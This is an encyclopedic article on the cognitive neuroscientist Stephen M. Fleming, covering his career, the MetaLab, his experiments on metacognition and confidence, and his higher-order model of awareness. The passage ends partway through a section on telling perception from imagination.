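# Stephen M. Fleming: career, research on metacognition, and work on AI consciousness

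## Education, posts and collaborators

Stephen M. Fleming is a cognitive neuroscientist at University College London (UCL), where he holds a chair and leads the MetaLab research group. He studies metacognition, which means monitoring and judging one's own thinking, memory or perception. He likes to illustrate it with the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, according to BrainFacts' *Metacognition* (2012). When the host asks "Is that your final answer?", the contestant has to stop thinking about history or geography and judge how likely they are to be right. Contestants who judge this well save their lifelines for the questions where they need them, instead of wasting them on answers they already knew or losing their money on a confident mistake.

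The other half of his work concerns phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, such as what it is like to see red or feel pain. Metacognition is easier to study because an experimenter can ask people how sure they are and compare their confidence with whether they were right. Nobody can check a report of what red looks like in that way. According to *Steve Fleming*, a profile from CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that made him a fellow, his working hypothesis is that metacognition and consciousness are closely linked. If he is right, methods that work on metacognition should reveal something about consciousness.

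### From music to the mind

Fleming considered a career in music before he became a scientist. Growing up in Manchester, he took sciences and music for his A levels, ran a home studio, recorded his schoolmates' bands and interned at companies that made music for film and television. He was one of very few in his school year who did not apply to university. Instead, he took a year off, planning to attend a performing arts institute in Liverpool afterwards. About halfway through that year, he concluded that he was not good enough to make a career of music.

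He was also reading popular science that year, and in a 2025 BJKS Podcast interview, *Steve Fleming*, he traced his change of direction to it. Steven Pinker's *How the Mind Works* (1997) introduced him to the idea that one can describe the mind as a kind of machinery, at the level of its software, without starting from neurons and synapses. He encountered the classic puzzles of the philosophy of mind in Rita Carter's *Consciousness* (2002), including whether there could be a "zombie", a being that behaves just like a person but has no experience. Carter discussed these puzzles alongside the brain-scanning methods then coming into use, and Fleming thought brain scanning might lead to progress on them. He no longer expects that, at least not directly, and now regards the puzzles as problems with our concepts.

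Fleming entered University College, Oxford, in 2003 and graduated in 2006 with a BA in Psychology with Physiology. In his final year he took an advanced option with his college tutor, the psychologist Paul Azzopardi. Fleming recalled in University College Oxford's *Spearman Medal* (2019) that the short, intensive course showed him how researchers could combine mathematical models of people's performance in experiments with the study of consciousness, though much of this was still only a theoretical possibility.

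Azzopardi studies blindsight, a condition in which people with certain kinds of brain damage say they see nothing but can still perform various tasks that depend on visual information. Blindsight is very useful for studying consciousness in the laboratory because it separates what people can do from what they say they are aware of. Fleming told BrainFacts' *Brain, Think on Thyself* in 2026 that as a student he did not yet know how to turn such ideas into something measurable, and that his career since then had been "inching towards" that goal.

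After Oxford, he took a master's degree at UCL's Institute of Cognitive Neuroscience and stayed at UCL for a PhD, which he finished in 2011. His supervisors were Ray Dolan and Chris Frith. Dolan, a neuroscientist who works on reward and decision-making, shared the one-million-euro Brain Prize for 2017 with Peter Dayan and Wolfram Schultz (Speaking of Research, *Winners of 2017 Brain Prize announced*, 2017). Frith is a neuropsychologist known for his work on schizophrenia and on how people understand their own and other people's minds.

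The thesis, *Criteria and awareness in perceptual decision* (2011), starts from the contrast between the feeling that experience is immediate and the amount of inference the brain must do to produce it. In this field, a criterion is the amount of evidence a person needs before saying "yes, I saw it". Two people with equally good eyesight can have different criteria and so report the same faint flash differently.

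Fleming told Cohen, in the student newspaper piece *Thinking about thinking, an interview with Dr Stephen Fleming*, that he began his PhD on the brain imaging of basic cognition. Towards the end, his older interest in consciousness led him to think he might study it through the brain processes behind metacognition. He therefore took up metacognition as a way to study consciousness, which matters for reading his later work. During the PhD he also joined a team under the UCL neuroscientist Geraint Rees. This collaboration produced the 2010 *Science* paper on brain structure and the accuracy of self-judgement that first made him well known.

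### New York, Oxford and a lab of his own

In 2011 Fleming won a Sir Henry Wellcome Postdoctoral Fellowship, which he used to work at New York University with Nathaniel Daw, who builds computational models of learning and choice. Under the scheme's final terms, Wellcome, the British medical research charity, gave each fellow £300,000 over four years, including salary.

In New York, Fleming planned to study the components of introspection separately. A tennis player who says a shot was good may mean that they aimed at the right spot or that they hit the ball where they aimed. Fleming and his colleagues there began designing a laboratory version of this distinction. Volunteers would watch a patch of moving dots, decide from the direction of motion which of two targets to go for, and then try to hit it. Blurring the motion would make the decision harder, and shrinking the target would make the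 action harder. The experimenters could then ask volunteers how confident they were in the decision and in the action separately. As many as half of patients with schizophrenia have badly impaired insight into their own illness, and Fleming hoped that such a task would eventually show which part of their self-monitoring had failed.

Accounts differ on where he spent the four years. University College's article places him in New York throughout. The Wellcome Trust's 2012 BrainFacts piece, written while he was there, mentions a plan to return to Britain to finish the fellowship, working with researchers at Oxford and at the Institute of Psychiatry in London. Academic Tree, a genealogy of researchers edited by its users, lists him under Oxford's psychology department from 2011 to 2015 and under UCL from 2015. He most likely held a single fellowship, with a long stay in New York and an Oxford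 affiliation alongside it. None of these accounts mentions a post at an Oxford college.

In New York, Fleming shared an eight-desk office with postdocs from several laboratories, including Daw's and that of the emotion researcher Elizabeth Phelps. Most of the people in those offices stayed in academia and went on to run research groups, and they are still in touch. He and Frith edited *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Metacognition* (2014), which the Leverhulme Trust later called the first book on the topic.

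Fleming started his lab at UCL in 2015. He recalls that for three or four months around then, he was first in every morning and worked until nine or ten at night, because he needed to publish papers left over from New York before applying for his next fellowship. He does not recommend living this way, and has called it a myth that young scientists must work to exhaustion.

Fleming received a Sir Henry Dale Fellowship, which the Wellcome Trust and the Royal Society ran together for scientists setting up independent groups. It covered the holder's salary, usually one further research post, and research costs, normally for five years and up to about £1.2 million. According to Wellcome's *Sir Henry Dale Fellowships (Closed)*, the host university was not supposed to ask the holder for more than six hours a week of teaching or administration.

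Wellcome awarded Fleming £844,232 on 31 May 2017, according to its data in 360Giving's *Improving self-awareness*. The planned dates for the award were June 2018 to July 2024. The lab was already three years old when the funding began, so the award did not pay for its founding.

The project was about "self-beliefs", people's estimates of their own abilities. A person with depression may be so sure of failing at something new that they never try it. Fleming proposed to find out how the brain builds such beliefs, what can change them, and how they influence later behaviour. He planned to locate brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen, and to measure its timing with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which picks up the magnetic fields of active neurons. He would also use large online samples to connect the laboratory measures to mental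 health. He hoped the work would lead to a treatment, possibly one in which people learn to alter their own brain activity while watching a readout of it.

Fleming became a professor sometime between June 2019, when University College London (UCL) still called him Dr Fleming, and January 2025, when he gave a prize lecture at the Royal Society as Professor of Cognitive Neuroscience in UCL's Department of Experimental Psychology. He has said that he moved his academic appointment to the psychology department essentially to get a tenured position, and the move had a drawback he did not foresee.

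### The MetaLab and its three sites

The drawback was that the group ended up in three buildings. The Royal Society's *How the human brain thinks about itself*, the announcement of the 2025 lecture, lists Fleming at UCL as a professor in Experimental Psychology, a principal investigator at the Functional Imaging Laboratory, and the head of a research group at the Max Planck UCL Centre for Computational Psychiatry and Ageing Research. Lab members work at all three sites. According to the MetaLab's handbook for members (2021), the sites are a few minutes' walk apart in central London.

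The MetaLab does much of its scanning at the Functional Imaging Laboratory in Queen Square, also called the Wellcome Centre for Human Neuroimaging, where students and postdocs from different groups share rooms. The lab mostly has its rooms to itself in the psychology department on Bedford Way.

The Max Planck UCL Centre is a joint venture between UCL and the Max Planck Society, the German research organisation. Dolan was a director of the centre when he won the Brain Prize. Computational psychiatry, one of the centre's two fields, tries to explain mental illness through mathematical models of how people learn and decide. To explain the motive for this work, Fleming told Cohen that a doctor who finds high blood pressure looks for the cause, whereas psychiatry still treats depression as a cluster of symptoms without knowing the underlying mechanism.

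Fleming is a group leader with his own programme at the Centre. According to the Max Planck UCL Centre for Computational Psychiatry and Ageing Research's page *Stephen Fleming*, the programme builds computational models of metacognition and conscious awareness and studies how mental health disorders alter both. His co-authors on the papers listed there include Dolan, Daw and Dayan. Dayan, a learning theorist, directed UCL's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit when he shared the 2017 prize. Marion Rouault is the first author of two of the listed papers, one on psychiatric symptoms and confidence and the other on how people form an overall view of their performance from single decisions.

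Partly because of the pandemic, Fleming no longer thinks that a lab can be split across three sites without harm as long as everyone attends the same meeting. He lived in Zagreb for about four years, starting around the beginning of the pandemic, and ran the London lab from there, at first almost entirely online and later by commuting. He often began the week with a written message to the whole group. While he was working mostly at a distance, he took on no new PhD students, because beginners need day-to-day guidance, and he left the postdocs largely to work independently.

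Each year he sends the lab an anonymous survey about how he runs it, and he told BJKS Podcast that people had been fairly positive about the Zagreb period, though a boss's survey of his own small staff is weak evidence. His own view is more mixed. He thought that projects kept moving and papers got written, but that ideas passed less easily from one line of work to another and newcomers probably had the hardest time.

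In August 2021, members could choose where to work, though the handbook warned that one or two fixed days a week were likely to follow. By 2025, Fleming expected everyone to come in on the two days of the lab meeting and the departmental seminar. Most of the group's research discussion takes place on Slack, and the handbook asks members to post questions in open channels so that others can use the answers. It also tells them to take their holidays and to remove work email from their phones while they are away.

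Fleming has become less anxious about supervising over time. When he first ran a lab, he felt he had to keep checking on people. He now thinks supervisors help most when a project is stuck or needs to be connected to another literature. Otherwise, he thinks people need time, because analysis and writing take longer than supervisors remember.

In the 1990s Frith organised a London meeting called Consciousness Club. Fleming has revived it as a seminar series with Nadine Dijkstra, a neuroscientist who studies how the brain tells imagination from perception. The Leverhulme Trust supports the series, which is meant for philosophers and psychologists as well as neuroscientists. Anyone can join the mailing list. Talks take place on Zoom, and the organisers post recordings when the speaker agrees. The programme in the MetaLab's *Consciousness Club* runs to June 2027. The autumn 2026 speakers included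 Seán Froudist-Walsh, on models of the whole cortex during conscious perception, and Qing Yu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, on how the brain coordinates several trains of thought.

### *Know Thyself*, prizes and later grants

Fleming wrote much of his popular book, *Know Thyself: The Science of Self-Awareness* (Basic Books, 2021), while he was a visiting researcher at another university before the pandemic. In it he suggests that the best mixture for getting on in life may be slight overconfidence and good metacognitive sensitivity, meaning confidence that reliably separates one's correct answers from one's errors. Slightly overconfident people seem decisive, so others like them and want them in charge, while sensitivity lets them notice when they are badly wrong. Fleming offers this as a hypothesis and sees a danger in it, because people who are confident but lack self-awareness get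 the same social reward. He would like schools to teach metacognition explicitly, as they teach mathematics or history. In 2024 he published a more technical survey of metacognition and confidence in the *Annual Review of Psychology*.

His main prizes are these:

| Year | Prize | Awarding body |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | William James Prize | Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness |
| 2016 | Wiley Prize in Psychology | British Academy |
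| 2018 | Philip Leverhulme Prize in Psychology | Leverhulme Trust |
| 2019 | Spearman Medal | British Psychological Society |
| 2024 | Francis Crick Medal and Lecture | Royal Society |

Fleming was one of thirty winners of the Philip Leverhulme Prize for 2018, according to the Leverhulme Trust's booklet *Philip Leverhulme Prizes Gala Dinner 2019* (2019). Rhodes (2018), in *Psychology strong in Leverhulme Prizes*, reported the same list of winners that November. Some biographies, such as Waking Up's *Stephen Fleming*, wrongly date the prize to 2017. Each winner received £100,000 to spend on research over two or three years. In its citation, the Trust praised him for tackling scientific problems that people had thought purely philosophical, and said his plans for future research included the links between metacognition and consciousness.

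Six years later, Fleming's citation in the Royal Society's *Francis Crick Medal and Lecture* began with "foundational questions about the neurobiology of conscious experience" and only then turned to metacognition. The medal goes each year to an early-career scientist in the biological sciences, within fifteen years of the PhD, and comes with £2,000.

CIFAR appointed Fleming a fellow in its Brain, Mind & Consciousness programme. From December 2023 to November 2026 he directed a $3.2 million project to test rival theories of consciousness against each other, with the Brussels psychologist Axel Cleeremans as co-director. The terms are set out in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Empirical tests of higher-order theories of consciousness (HOTTEST)*. He also holds a Frontier Research award from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funder, for "Computational components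 of conscious awareness". UKRI created these awards for researchers in Britain who had won European Research Council grants. Fleming had won a Consolidator grant, which is meant for mid-career scientists.

By February 2025 the UKRI award was funding a new two-year post. The advertisement, UCL's *Research Fellow* (2025), describes a project that builds models of conscious awareness on the assumption that the brain works with probabilities, and tests them with confidence ratings, very high-field fMRI and a newer form of MEG. It also mentions parallel research in the lab on signs of metacognition and consciousness in artificial systems. Fleming has done that research largely with people other than his earlier imaging and modelling collaborators, including the psychologist Clara Colombatto and the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who worked with him on what the public believes about AI minds.

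## Experiments on how people judge their own decisions

Most of Fleming's experiments follow one basic design, in which people make many difficult decisions and rate after each one how sure they are.

### The standard experiment

In a typical version, two circles filled with dots appear on a screen for 0.7 seconds, and the volunteer presses a key to indicate which has more dots. One circle holds 50 dots and the other has perhaps three or four more or fewer, so the volunteer is often partly guessing. They then rate their confidence from 1 (low) to 6 (high). Nobody tells them whether they were right. After about 200 trials, the experimenter checks whether the volunteer was more confident when they were correct.

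A computer adjusts the difficulty by making the difference one dot smaller after two correct answers in a row and one dot larger after an error. In theory this "staircase" keeps everyone close to 71% correct. Without it, people with sharper eyesight would seem to have better metacognition, because people can more easily tell their right answers from their wrong ones when the task is easy.

Suppose two people each judge 100 pairs of circles. Both get 75 right, and both report high confidence on 65 trials.

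| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, high confidence | 60 | 49 |
| Correct, low confidence | 15 | 26 |
| Wrong, high confidence | 5 | 16 |
| Wrong, low confidence | 20 | 9 |

The first person was highly confident on 80% of their correct trials and 20% of their errors. The second was highly confident on 65% of their correct trials and 64% of their errors, so their confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right. Only the first has good metacognitive sensitivity. Both have the same metacognitive bias, the general tendency to be over- or underconfident, because they are equally accurate and report high confidence equally often.

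Researchers measure sensitivity with signal detection theory, which assumes that each glance at the circles gives some evidence for "left" or "right", and that this evidence varies randomly from trial to trial. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the average evidence on "left" trials and the average on "right" trials, in standard deviations of that variation. Someone who is only guessing has a d′ of 0, and someone who gets 75% right without favouring either side has a d′ of about 1.35.

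Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau extended the idea to confidence with a measure called meta-d′. It is the d′ that would produce a person's pattern of confidence ratings if the ratings used all the evidence behind the choices. Suppose a third person also has a d′ of 1.35, but their ratings are only as informative as expected from a d′ of 1.08. Their metacognitive efficiency, meta-d′/d′, is 1.08 / 1.35 = 0.8, compared with the theory's ideal of 1.

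Small differences in the raw data can change the efficiency estimate considerably. Someone with a d′ of 1.35 and an efficiency of 1 who reports high confidence on 65 of 100 trials should be right on about 54 of those and wrong on 11. At an efficiency of 0.8, the numbers are about 53 and 12. Experimenters therefore need hundreds of trials, and they usually offer more than two levels of confidence.

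Dividing meta-d′ by d′ is supposed to remove the effect of how well people do the task. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested this ratio and 16 other measures on six existing datasets. Meta-d′ on its own rose by about 2.5 standard deviations from the hardest to the easiest conditions. The ratio fell by about 0.18 standard deviations, so the division works fairly well but slightly overcorrects. The ratio rose somewhat when Rahnev recoded the ratings to make people look more confident.

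Reliability is a bigger problem. When Rahnev compared the same people's efficiency scores from different days, the correlation was only 0.42 with 400 trials a day and 0.16 with 50. Researchers can still use the ratio to compare conditions within the same people, but it is a poor way to rank individuals, and several of the field's best-known studies depend on differences between individuals.

### Confidence as an inference about oneself

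The first person in the example, with 60 and 5, did better than the "ideal" 54 and 11, so their efficiency would be about 2. This should be impossible if confidence rests on exactly the evidence that drove the choice, since confidence could not then be better informed than the choice was. Yet *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) reports that experiments routinely find values above 1. People also often know they have pressed the wrong key almost as soon as they press it. The simplest theory cannot explain this either. It implies that they would have pressed the other key if the evidence had favoured it, so their confidence should never fall below 50%.

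One remedy is a postdecisional model, in which evidence keeps arriving after the choice. A person might choose "left", go on processing what they saw, and come to think "right" was more likely. The model accounts for error detection and for efficiencies above 1. Fleming and Daw proposed a second-order model, in which the choice and the confidence rating are based on separate samples of evidence. The samples are usually correlated, because both come from the same stimulus and the same brain, but each has its own noise.

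On this view, judging one's own decision is the same kind of problem as judging somebody else's. Suppose you and a friend both glimpse the circles, and the friend presses "left". To work out how likely the friend is to be right, you should consider what you saw yourself. You should also consider how likely the friend would have been to press "left" if left were correct, and how likely if it were not. In symbols, with d for the true answer, a for the action and X for the evidence available to the person judging confidence:

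P(d | X, a) ∝ P(d | X) × P(a | X, d)

The first term on the right is what the evidence now suggests about the circles, and the second is the information that the key press adds. In the model, people apply this calculation to their own key presses.

Fleming and Daw's model implies that people treat their own actions as evidence. If your second sample is balanced between left and right, the simplest model puts your confidence at 50%. In one of Fleming and Daw's simulations it was about 70%, because the simulation took into account that the person's choices were usually right. Their model therefore predicts that when people rate their confidence after choosing rather than before, they will be better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and less confident overall. While revising the paper, Fleming and Daw came across an anagram experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues that had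 made this comparison. Participants did tell their right answers from their wrong ones better when they rated their confidence after choosing. Their confidence was also lower, but not significantly.

In the model, bias can also arise when people misjudge how noisy their own evidence is, which makes them systematically over- or underconfident even if they reason correctly from that evidence.

The simpler models are special cases of the second-order model, so its ability to explain whatever they explain is only weak evidence for it. For example, all three models can explain why confidence usually rises with the strength of the stimulus on correct trials and falls on errors. The effect of people's own actions on their confidence favours the second-order model, but Fleming and Daw cite only one direct test, an experiment that confirmed half of the prediction. They do not claim that people always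 judge themselves as the second-order model describes.

### Brain structure and brain damage

The study that established Fleming's reputation was *Relating Introspective Accuracy to Individual Differences in Brain Structure* (2010). He worked with Rimona Weil, Zoltan Nagy, Dolan and Rees to find out whether people with better metacognition have differently structured brains. Thirty-two healthy volunteers saw two displays of striped patches in quick succession and chose the one containing a patch with higher contrast. They then rated their confidence from 1 to 6. A staircase procedure adjusted the difficulty to keep everyone between 70% and 74% correct.

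The team scored each person's metacognition from how often they gave high confidence ratings when they were right and when they were wrong. A score of 0.5 means that confidence ratings don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all, and 1 means that they do so perfectly. The two invented people above would score 0.80 and 0.51. The real volunteers ranged from 0.55 to 0.75, and their scores were unrelated to their small differences in accuracy. Scores from the two halves of each person's data correlated at 0.69, so the differences between people were not just noise.

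People with higher scores had more grey matter in the right anterior prefrontal cortex, at the very front of the brain. The volume of this region was unrelated to how well people did the task or how confident they were overall. The white matter that connects the front parts of the two hemispheres also differed in people with higher scores. Fleming and his colleagues warned that they could not tell from a correlation whether the anatomy caused the better metacognition. Experience might have shaped both, so they wondered whether people could train the ability.

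Later work offers some support. In *Metacognitive ability correlates with hippocampal and prefrontal microstructure* (2017), Allen, Glen and colleagues cited two studies, from 2013 and 2015, that had linked metacognition to the volume of the same region. They then scanned 48 people with a method that estimates how much myelin, the fatty insulation around nerve fibres, the tissue contains. People with better metacognition had higher readings in the right anterior prefrontal cortex. This supports the location but is not a strict replication, because the team measured a different property of the tissue. They also looked first at spots that earlier studies had reported, and Rees belonged to both teams.

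Such studies have a poor record overall. In *Empirical examination of the replicability of associations*, researchers repeatedly drew smaller samples from a larger one and correlated grey matter with psychological test scores. For a given score, negative correlations were as likely as positive ones. Rahnev adds that metacognition scores vary so much from day to day that studies relating them to something as stable as brain structure may need very large samples. The 2010 study's 32 participants are too few to establish how strong the link is, even if it is real.

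Fleming has come to a similar view. He told BrainFacts in 2026 that comparing the brains of people with better and worse metacognition had proved a "limited" approach, and that researchers now mostly follow brain activity from trial to trial within the same person. By his account, they have found several stages this way. Neurons in visual areas reflect how uncertain the image is. Parts of the prefrontal cortex then track confidence in a more general form, and continue to do so after the decision. The frontopolar areas, at the front of the prefrontal cortex, become active when people have to report their confidence or act on it deliberately.

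Studies of brain damage give better evidence about causes. In *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014) tested seven patients who had lost tissue in the anterior prefrontal cortex through surgery for tumours or epilepsy. The comparison groups were 11 patients who had had temporal lobe surgery and 19 healthy people. Everyone did 200 trials of the dot task and 200 trials of a memory task, in which they studied lists of 50 words and then picked which of two words had been on the list.

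The three groups were equally accurate and equally confident. But the prefrontal patients were much worse at telling when their answers about the dots were right, with an efficiency averaging 0.46, compared with 0.84 for the temporal lobe patients and 0.88 for the healthy group. Their efficiency on the words was 1.04, similar to the others' 0.92 and 1.09. Fleming and colleagues concluded that metacognition of perception and metacognition of memory depend on partly separate brain systems.

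The study had only seven patients, and their damage extended beyond the region of interest. The team also acknowledged another explanation, which they thought less likely: if judging one's perception is harder than judging one's memory, damage to a single shared system could show up only in the harder task. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* supports this explanation to some extent. Across four tasks, efficiency was lowest for visual perception, and in five of the six pairings, people who were efficient at one task tended to be efficient at the other. The patients' difficulty judging their perception is a fairly solid finding. It is less certain that metacognition divides into separate systems, and settling that would take patients with the opposite pattern, who judge their memory poorly but their perception normally.

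### Anxiety, compulsivity and confidence

By the late 2010s the lab was running the dot task online, which gave it far larger samples. *Psychiatric Symptom Dimensions Are Associated With Dissociable Shifts in Metacognition* (Rouault, Seow and colleagues, 2018) analysed data from 995 people from the general population in two experiments. Each participant did 210 trials and then filled in questionnaires about psychiatric symptoms. In the first experiment, people with more symptoms of depression or anxiety were less confident, though they did the task just as well.

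For the second experiment, the team added a staircase procedure and more questionnaires. Across all 209 questions, they found three groups of symptoms that tended to occur together, which they labelled "anxious-depression", "compulsive behaviour and intrusive thought", and "social withdrawal". Confidence fell as anxious-depression rose (regression coefficient −0.20 per standard deviation of the symptom score) and increased with compulsive behaviour and intrusive thought (0.23). None of the three was associated with better or worse performance.

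Ordinary questionnaire scores had not revealed the overconfidence. People who scored high on one dimension tended to score high on the other, so someone who is both anxious and compulsive may look normally confident because the two effects cancel out.

These are shifts in bias. Rouault and colleagues also saw slightly higher efficiency with anxious-depression and slightly lower efficiency with compulsivity, but neither result survived correction for the number of tests. *Metacognitive biases in anxiety-depression and compulsivity extend across perception and memory*, a later study by other researchers, again found that the two dimensions had opposite effects on confidence, although the evidence on compulsivity was only partial in comparisons between tasks. Hohendorf and Bauer's *Metacognitive sensitivity and symptoms of mental disorder* (2023) reviewed 20 studies and found reduced sensitivity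 in people with symptoms related to psychosis, but no significant difference for other symptoms. So anxious people seem to know which of their answers are better, but rate all of them lower.

Fleming told BrainFacts that anxious and depressed people have moments of high confidence as often as anyone else, but these do not raise their overall view of how they are doing, whereas moments of low confidence lower it. When an experimenter tells them they were right, they take in that feedback normally.

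Katyal and Fleming (2026), in *Gender and anxiety reveal distinct computational sources of underconfidence*, studied what happens between the decision and the confidence rating. They pooled four datasets, two of them from the 2018 study, for a total of 1,447 people. Anxious people were less confident than others, and the gap was wider among people who took longer to give their rating. Women were on average less confident than men, but this gap was narrower among people who took longer.

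To explain the difference, Katyal and Fleming built a model in which evidence keeps accumulating after the choice, as in the postdecisional account above. Both anxious people and women seemed to apply a stricter standard before reporting high confidence. The later evidence was biased against the choice only in anxious people, so more time made their underconfidence worse. For women, extra time seems to let evidence about their performance outweigh an initial assumption that they have probably done badly.

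Drawing on this work, Fleming told BrainFacts that people who know they are prone to this kind of anxiety should avoid thinking too much about a choice once they have made it. The advice may be sound, but it goes beyond the data. The volunteers gave their ratings at their own pace, and those who rated slowly may differ in other ways from those who rated quickly. The pattern for anxiety was also clear in only two of the four datasets, with a trend in the same direction in the others. An experiment that set the delay at random would be a much better test.

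### Radical beliefs

Rollwage, Dolan and Fleming (2018), in *Metacognitive Failure as a Feature of Those Holding Radical Beliefs*, used the dot task to study why people with extreme political views are often very sure of them. These people might be overconfident in general, or they might be bad at noticing when they are wrong. Political questions are a poor way to find out which, because people care about the answers and there may be no agreed truth. The dot task avoids both problems because it has a correct answer in which hardly anyone has a stake.

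The team tested 381 Americans online and then repeated the experiment with another 417. They used questionnaires to score participants on political orientation, authoritarianism and what they called dogmatic intolerance, a mixture of rigid belief and intolerance of other people's opinions. Dogmatic intolerance was highest at the two ends of the political spectrum. Participants then did 60 trials of the dot task and rated their confidence, earning more money the better their confidence matched their accuracy.

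More dogmatic people did the task as well as others and were not significantly more confident overall, but they were less able to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Conservatives were somewhat overconfident but no less able to tell the two apart.

In another 120 trials, participants saw a second burst of dots after choosing and before rating their confidence. This extra evidence always pointed to the correct answer, so people who had chosen wrongly should have become less sure. Dogmatic people lowered their confidence less than others did after a wrong choice, but raised it about as much after a correct one. In the model that best explained these differences, radical participants still used the new dots but gave extra weight to the option they had already chosen, so they needed stronger evidence to change their minds.

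The effects are small: dogmatism and sensitivity shared about 1% of their variance in both samples, and no measure of radicalism shared more than about 3% with any metacognitive measure. Rollwage and colleagues used meta-d′ instead of the ratio, but they kept accuracy similar with a staircase and controlled for the remaining differences, so task performance probably does not explain the result. Sixty trials per person is also few, given what Rahnev later found about reliability, but the resulting noise would normally be more likely to hide a real relationship than to create a false one, and the main result appeared in both samples. Rollwage and colleagues suggest that the link might be stronger for people's insight into their reasoning or values than for insight into their visual judgements, but they did not test this. One can therefore infer very little about a person's politics from their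 confidence about dots, and Fleming told BrainFacts that poor metacognition is far from the only cause of polarisation.

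## Theories of consciousness and the checklist for AI

In the dot task, volunteers judge how likely they are to have answered correctly. Researchers who study awareness usually ask whether the volunteer saw anything. Fleming treats these as closely related questions in his theoretical work. People have to work out how far to trust their own choice when they rate their confidence, and whether their visual system is picking up something real or just producing noise when they say whether they saw something.

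### First-order and higher-order theories

When an experimenter flashes a word on a screen and then covers it with a pattern, volunteers say they saw the word if the gap between the two is long enough, but say they saw nothing if it is very short. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues found that the brain still processes the meaning of an unseen word. Processing a word is therefore not enough to make someone aware of it, and theories disagree about what else is needed.

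First-order theories explain consciousness by properties of the perceptual representation itself, such as its strength. The best known is global workspace theory, which holds that the brain consists of many specialised systems and that information becomes conscious when it is broadcast to all of them. On this theory, the brain's representation of the unseen word never reached the other systems. Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious when another state in the same mind monitors or represents it. On these theories, the word could influence a person's reasoning and still be unconscious, if nothing in their mind registered that they were seeing it.

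*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that higher-order theorists often cite. Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham asked volunteers to identify a masked shape and then say whether they had seen it or guessed. Volunteers were equally accurate under two of the masking conditions, but they said they had seen the shape more often under one than the other. Higher-order theorists argue that broadcasting information ought to improve performance, so a difference in awareness without a difference in accuracy counts against the workspace theory. This argument depends on the workspace theory making that prediction.

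### How HOSS works

Fleming's own proposal is the higher-order state space model (HOSS), which he published in a journal in 2020. *Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space* (Fleming, 2019) describes the model as having three levels. The bottom level is the sensory input, X. The middle level contains the perceptual states, W, one for each thing the input might represent, such as an apple or an orange, plus one for nothing. The top level is a very simple awareness state, A, which represents only how likely it is that something is there.

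To answer "Did you see anything?", the model adds up the evidence for everything that might be present and compares the total with the evidence for nothing:

P(A | X) ∝ P(A) × Σ P(W | A) × P(X | W)

P(A) is how likely it seemed beforehand that something would appear. P(W | A) is how likely each content is if something is there, and P(X | W) is how well that content explains the input. The sum is over all contents.

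Suppose stripes appear on half the trials, tilted left or right equally often. A flash produces input with a likelihood of 0.20 if the stripes tilt left, 0.02 if they tilt right and 0.05 if there is nothing. The average for the two tilts is 0.11, so the probability that something is there is 0.11 / (0.11 + 0.05), or 69%. A weaker flash might give likelihoods of 0.02, 0.002 and 0.05. The probability that something is there is now only 18%, so the person reports seeing nothing. But a left tilt is still ten times as likely as a right tilt, so someone forced to guess the tilt would usually be correct.

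Fleming predicted that switching off the brain areas behind the awareness state could stop people reporting what they see without making them worse at telling stimuli apart. This would resemble blindsight, which first interested him as a student. The prediction is hard to refute because Fleming also said that a negative result would not be surprising, since other parts of the same flexible network might take over.

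In the model, deciding that something is there changes many more beliefs at the middle level than deciding that nothing is there. This is because people can see a vast number of things, but failing to see a circle is much like failing to see a square. Fleming measured these changes in simulations with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far new evidence moves a set of probabilities. The middle level changed much more when the model's output was "seen" than when it was "unseen", but the top level changed by about the same amount either way.

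Fleming used this asymmetry to reinterpret "global ignition", the surge of activity across frontal and parietal cortex that often accompanies reports of seeing something. Workspace theorists regard the surge as the broadcast. In HOSS, it reflects the larger change in beliefs that comes with deciding something is there.

The theories also differ about what happens in the brain when people actively decide that nothing was there. By Fleming's account, the workspace theory predicts a quiet prefrontal cortex, because nothing has entered the workspace, whereas HOSS predicts a signal for absence about as strong as the one for presence. He cited a 2012 experiment in which Katharina Merten and Andreas Nieder trained monkeys to report whether a faint shape had appeared. The monkeys found out only after a delay which lever movement meant "yes", so the researchers could separate the decision from the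 movement. Different groups of prefrontal neurons responded to "seen" and "unseen", with similar strength and timing. This fits HOSS, but it was not a new test, because the data were seven years old when Fleming wrote.

Fleming described HOSS as having the "modest" aim of explaining how people report their awareness. He also offered a stronger interpretation, in which awareness itself depends on the same mechanism. Even under that interpretation, he thought the higher-order state might be necessary but not sufficient for awareness.

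### Telling perception from imagination

Imagining something also activates the visual system, so the mind needs some way of telling imagination from perception. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023) studied how it does this in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*. Volunteers imagined a pattern of tilted stripes while looking at flickering visual noise, and rated how vivid their imagery was. On the last trial, without warning, faint real stripes gradually appeared in the noise, either at the angle the volunteer was imagining or at right angles to it. Volunteers rated their imagery again and then said whether they thought there had been a real stimulus. Each person did only one such trial, because people who know that real stimuli may appear start looking for them.

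Dijkstra and Fleming compared three models. If people keep imagination and perception separate, the angle of the imagined stripes should not matter. If the brain discounts whatever a person intends to imagine, people should miss real stripes more often when the angles match. Mary Cheves West Perky reported this kind of miss in 1910, when her volunteers mistook faint projected pictures for their own imagery. If the brain instead adds the two signals together and checks whether the total is strong enough to be real, matching stripes should seem real more often.

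The results from 272 people supported the third model. When the angles matched, 41% judged the stripes to be real, compared with 25% when the angles differed. Among those with matching stripes, people who thought the stripes were real also rated their imagery as more vivid (3.12 on average, compared with 2.16). They might have been rating the real stripes by mistake, so Dijkstra and Fleming tested another 339 people with no real stripes on the last trial. Again, those who wrongly thought they had seen something reported more vivid imagery (2.80 compared with 2.29).

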